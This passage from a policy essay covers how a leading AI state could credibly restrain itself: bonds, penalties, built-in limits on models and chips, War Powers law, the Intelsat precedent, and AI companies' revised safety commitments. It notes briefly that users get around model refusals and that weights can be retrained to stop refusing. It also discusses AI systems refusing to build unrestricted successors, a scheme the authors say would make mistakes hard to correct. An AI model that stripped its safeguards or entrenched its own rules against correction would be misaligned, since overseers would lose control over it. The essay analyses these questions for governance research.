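If breaking the promise gains 100 and costs 10 in reputation, and the chance of forfeiting the bond is 0.6, the bond must exceed 90 ÷ 0.6, or 150. It has to be worth more than the gain because the leader expects to get away with the breach four times in ten. (In Patell and Guest's simpler model, forfeiture is certain and reputation plays no part, so the bond only has to equal the gain.)

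As the leader grows stronger, all three of the other numbers can move the wrong way.

| Situation | Gain | Loss of reputation | Chance of forfeiting the bond | Bond must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the leader makes the promise | 100 | 10 | 0.6 | 150 |
| It no longer needs a good reputation | 100 | 0 | 0.6 | 167 |
| Others also find it harder to enforce the penalty | 100 | 0 | 0.3 | 333 |
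| The gain also triples | 300 | 0 | 0.3 | 1,000 |

A bond of 200 would be more than enough at the start but only a fifth of what is needed at the end. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the bond as the economy grows, or using things that AI would not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. Increasing the bond is the better idea, because a government willing to destroy another country would probably not be deterred by the loss of artefacts. However, the leader would have to keep adding to the bond just as its need for other countries' trust declined.

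If the leader gets its assets back on a fixed date, an aggressive government can wait until then to break its commitments. One answer is to use assets that the leader can keep using while someone else holds them. The United States could house many of its AI chips in another country and run them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its commitments. Alternatively, the holder could return the assets a set number of years after American AI reached an agreed level. That would give rivals time to catch up or negotiate, though it would not bind the United States permanently.

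### Who could hold the bond

A state strong enough to overpower a rival might also be strong enough to take back the bond it had posted with the holder. Patell and Guest reply that the holder could destroy the assets as soon as it saw an attack begin, so the leader would have to strike the victim and the holder at the same moment, which is harder than striking one of them. But the holder would have to notice the attack in time and then provoke a state that had just shown its strength.

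A suitable holder is hard to name. An ally such as Japan relies on American protection and would have strong reason to ignore a breach. China would be willing to punish one, but no American government would put its best chips there. The United Arab Emirates, where American companies are already building large data centres, is closer to neutral. But Clayton and colleagues estimate that a cut-off by the United States and its allies would cost Emirati firms about 30 percent of their profits, so the Emirates too could be afraid to act. The United Nations has no territory or army of its own.

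Dividing the bond among several countries would make it harder for the leader to recover, but any of them might threaten to destroy its share to get something unrelated. Patell and Guest similarly worry that the ability to make binding promises could help adversaries extract unreasonable promises.

A penalty could also take effect automatically. Patell and Guest imagine a switch that cuts the power to important military data centres if sensors detect an American first strike. Their precedent is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint of serious non-compliance unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But those sanctions could fall only on Iran, and the United States faced no comparable penalty when it left the agreement in 2018. The precedent shows that strong states can design an automatic penalty for a weaker one, which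 is much easier than getting a dominant state to accept one for itself.

American dependence on Taiwanese and Dutch chip suppliers is the closest thing to a working constraint on the United States, although nobody arranged it. It protects supplier countries far better than it protects China or Russia.

### Taking the option away

If the leader couldn't trample anyone, its intentions and the size of the penalty for doing so would no longer matter. Patell and Guest consider several ways to restrict what American AI could do.

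The simplest way for an AI leader to bind itself is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their AI systems should behave. A system that followed such a rule would refuse to help plan an attack on another country. But developers can't yet make their systems refuse reliably, and users often find ways around the rules. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can also cheaply retrain it to stop refusing, so a government could make a version that obeyed its orders.

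Another approach is to build limits into AI chips so that nobody could use them to develop certain dangerous abilities. The designers of one such mechanism estimated in 2025 that the technology might need several more years. Even if it worked, an AI system with no information about weapons could still make discoveries in materials or manufacturing that led to them. A limit broad enough to prevent that would also block much useful science.

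The United States could also restrict the weapons themselves. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. The idea comes from the engineer Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. The shields' sensors would have to determine who attacked first, and both sides would have reasons to fool them. A missile that disables itself on entering a particular country's airspace would be easier to build, because it would only have to track its own location. But these restrictions would do little to reassure rivals if the United States also kept a large arsenal of unrestricted weapons.

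All these measures would be hard to verify. A rival would have to confirm that the AI systems it knew about could not or would not help with an attack, and that the United States had no secret ones. The first check might require American companies to reveal technical details they want to keep from competitors. The second might require tracking much of the country's computing power.

Even a properly restricted system could help build a successor without the restriction. In theory, each system could refuse to work on any successor that lacked the restriction. Patell and Guest warn that such refusals would make mistakes very hard to correct, and that someone could use the same method to make bad rules permanent.

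Domestic laws are easier for a rival to check because it can read them. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president who uses force without prior approval must tell Congress within 48 hours and stop within 60 days unless Congress agrees. But the Obama administration argued that its 2011 air strikes in Libya were not the kind of "hostilities" that start the 60-day clock. An attack with AI-designed weapons might also end within hours, before either deadline. A 2014 bill to strengthen consultation would not have covered such an attack either, since it applied only to combat that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week.

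Patell and Guest therefore suggest requiring the president to consult Congress before any use of force. They also want to close gaps in the rules on secrecy. A president can indefinitely hide a covert action from most of Congress, and the defence secretary can limit reports on the most secret weapons programmes to a handful of members. They would also put people with a record of restraint in charge of such programmes, though the type shift problem applies to those people too.

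The Supreme Court's ruling against the emergency tariffs in February 2026 suggests that domestic law can restrain a president on matters that affect other countries. But American importers had lost money and could sue. Few people in the United States would have a similar interest in suing to protect a foreign adversary, and Congress would have to turn down an advantage for its own country. New rules on AI weapons might also alarm rivals by suggesting that such weapons were close.

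### Whether partial reassurance is enough

None of these measures would satisfy Hendrycks and Khoja (2025). *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that states cannot trust a rival not to use superhuman AI against them, and that Russia, for example, would take no comfort from American assurances. Both this paper and *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Hendrycks co-wrote, predict that rivals will threaten sabotage instead. Rivals can carry out the threat because large data centres give off too much heat to hide easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and the chip supply chain is fragile. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to turn these threats into a more stable system, with warnings, gradual escalation and eventually inspections.

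Patell and Guest reply that this overlooks that trust can be built deliberately. They accept that their measures would probably not fully reassure a rival that was sure the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to trample it. But real governments are unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States would gain it, and what the United States would then do.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this uncertainty helps. Suppose a rival sees a 60 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70 percent chance that the United States would then get it, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then use it to trample the rival. The chance of disaster is about 25 percent, above the 20 percent that the rival would accept in the earlier example. If modest measures cut the chance of being trampled to 40 percent, the chance of disaster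 falls to about 17 percent and the rival holds back. A rival that was certain the advantage was possible and that the United States would get it would hold back only if the chance of being trampled fell to 20 percent.

This reply works better against preventive war than against sabotage. The 20 percent limit assumed that the rival would lose a fifth as much by going to war as it feared losing otherwise. If it launched a cyberattack that nobody could trace, it might lose only a fiftieth as much. It would then attack if the danger exceeded 2 percent, and no plausible set of promises would bring the danger that low. Restraint could therefore make war less likely, and Hendrycks and Khoja could still be right about sabotage.

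Their alternative also has a time limit, since rivals have to act before the leader gains its advantage. But it offers one answer to who should hold a bond. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to fortify their AI projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. A leader that leaves its data centres exposed gives its rivals something to destroy, though it can start fortifying them at any time.

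### Intelsat

The United States has at least once promised to share control of a technology while it was far ahead. In 1964 it founded Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites, with Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries as the other main founders. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes it as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the best humans at essentially all economically important mental work. Forethought's later proposal, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, aims in part to keep the leading country from becoming a dictatorship.

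The United States could have built a satellite network alone, but it worked with other countries because it wanted to win over poorer ones and deny the Soviet Union a propaganda victory. Under the interim agreements of 1964, it held 60.1 percent of the votes, and its share could not fall below 50.5 percent. The most important decisions needed the support of members with another 12.5 percent of the votes. A private American company, COMSAT, managed the network. In return, the United States promised to negotiate permanent terms later, which it expected to be less favorable to it.

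The United States kept that promise. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share of the votes at 40 percent and transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself by 1979. This is good evidence that a leading state can honour an agreement to give up control. But everyone had expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the case fits Ikenberry's argument about leaders that expect to decline. Forethought acknowledges that a country whose lead was growing might be less willing to make the same trade.

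The United States was less faithful to another part of the arrangement. It had insisted on a single global network, while France led a group of countries that wanted to allow regional ones. According to *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit?* (Schwartz, 1986), the compromise allowed a separate international system for public services if it would not do Intelsat significant economic harm. Members then launched several, including a European network and an Arab one.

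From 1983, five American companies applied to run international satellite services that would compete with Intelsat. Reagan (1984), in *Memorandum on International Communications Satellite Systems*, declared separate systems "required in the national interest". The wording came from the Communications Satellite Act of 1962, in which Congress reserved the right to create additional systems, two years before Intelsat existed. American regulators conditionally authorised the competitors in July 1985. By about then, the American share of Intelsat's votes had fallen to 24 percent, according to Goodale, in *The New Cable-TV Act*.

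The United States took steps to meet its obligations. It barred the new companies from the public telephone network, Intelsat's main business, and promised to consult Intelsat. A 1985 law reproduced in the U.S. Code (2011) also required the new systems to avoid doing Intelsat significant economic harm. But most of the companies wanted to serve the busy routes between the United States and Europe, where the countries that agreed to the compromise had not expected separate systems to compete.

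Competition later forced Intelsat to cut its prices in rich countries. Because it could not charge different prices to different countries, poorer ones got the cuts too, and rich members lost interest in supporting it. The Cold War had also ended, so the United States had less reason to use satellites to court developing countries. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

The United States thus followed the procedures of the agreement while abandoning the single network it had once demanded. Partners might expect something similar from an AI leader, which could keep the letter of a promise and authorise its own companies to work around it. The Intelsat case isn't evidence of what would happen after a leader gained a decisive advantage, since communications satellites never gave the United States one. Forethought leaves open whether anyone could enforce an agreement in that case.

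### Promises by AI companies

AI companies have also made promises about what they would do with more powerful systems. These promises matter to foreign governments, which may not distinguish companies from the state. Patell and Guest note that Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an extension of American power.

One proposal relies on companies not knowing which of them will succeed. Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI companies would promise to donate part of their profits if those profits became a significant share of world output. The promise costs little in advance, because for a company with a 1 percent chance of such profits, the expected cost is only a hundredth of the donation. Countries could make similar promises while unsure who would lead, but the United States already expects to lead.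 A court could also enforce a company's promise as a contract, at least until the company grew rich enough to influence the government.

The best-documented broken promise is Anthropic's commitment to pause development if its safeguards fell behind the abilities of its models. Anthropic made the commitment in a policy published in September 2023, and 11 other companies later adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment. Its main stated reason is that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

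Anthropic's announcement (2026) gave further reasons. The company had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but this didn't prove that they were dangerous, and longer studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. The American government had shown little interest in regulating AI safety, and one company could not achieve the strongest safeguards alone. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause.

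Like the satellite law of 1962, Anthropic's policy contained a way out before anyone needed it. From the second version on, the company had stated that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same thresholds without equivalent ones. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post explaining the change, concedes that it was still easy to get the impression that the policy was a binding commitment. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in the company. They were critical at first but came to see the new policy more favourably, because it kept existing safeguards, required regular risk reports and was more honest about what the company would do. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

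Other companies have changed their promises too. In February 2025, Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons. That April, OpenAI said it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Like a dominant state, a company facing competition writes its own promise, judges whether it has kept it and can change it alone. But the two face nearly opposite pressures. Anthropic dropped its commitment because it feared falling behind, whereas the worry about an AI leader is that nobody will be close enough to restrain it. Under its new policy, Anthropic still promises that, while it believes it has a significant lead, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risks are contained. It also promises to delay if every competitor with a comparable model has strong safeguards and its own fall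 short. A company can restrain itself with less risk of falling behind when it has a lead or when its competitors show restraint too. A state with a decisive lead could also restrain itself without falling behind, but it would have far more to gain from abandoning that restraint.

Anthropic's reversal is therefore better evidence about the United States today, with its lead of a few months over China, than about a state with a decisive advantage. A government with a narrow lead could easily argue, as the company did, that restraint would only hand the lead to someone less careful.

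Governments can also make the decision for a company. California and New York have passed laws requiring leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Congress is the only legislature with that authority over the United States, and it can repeal any limit it imposes.
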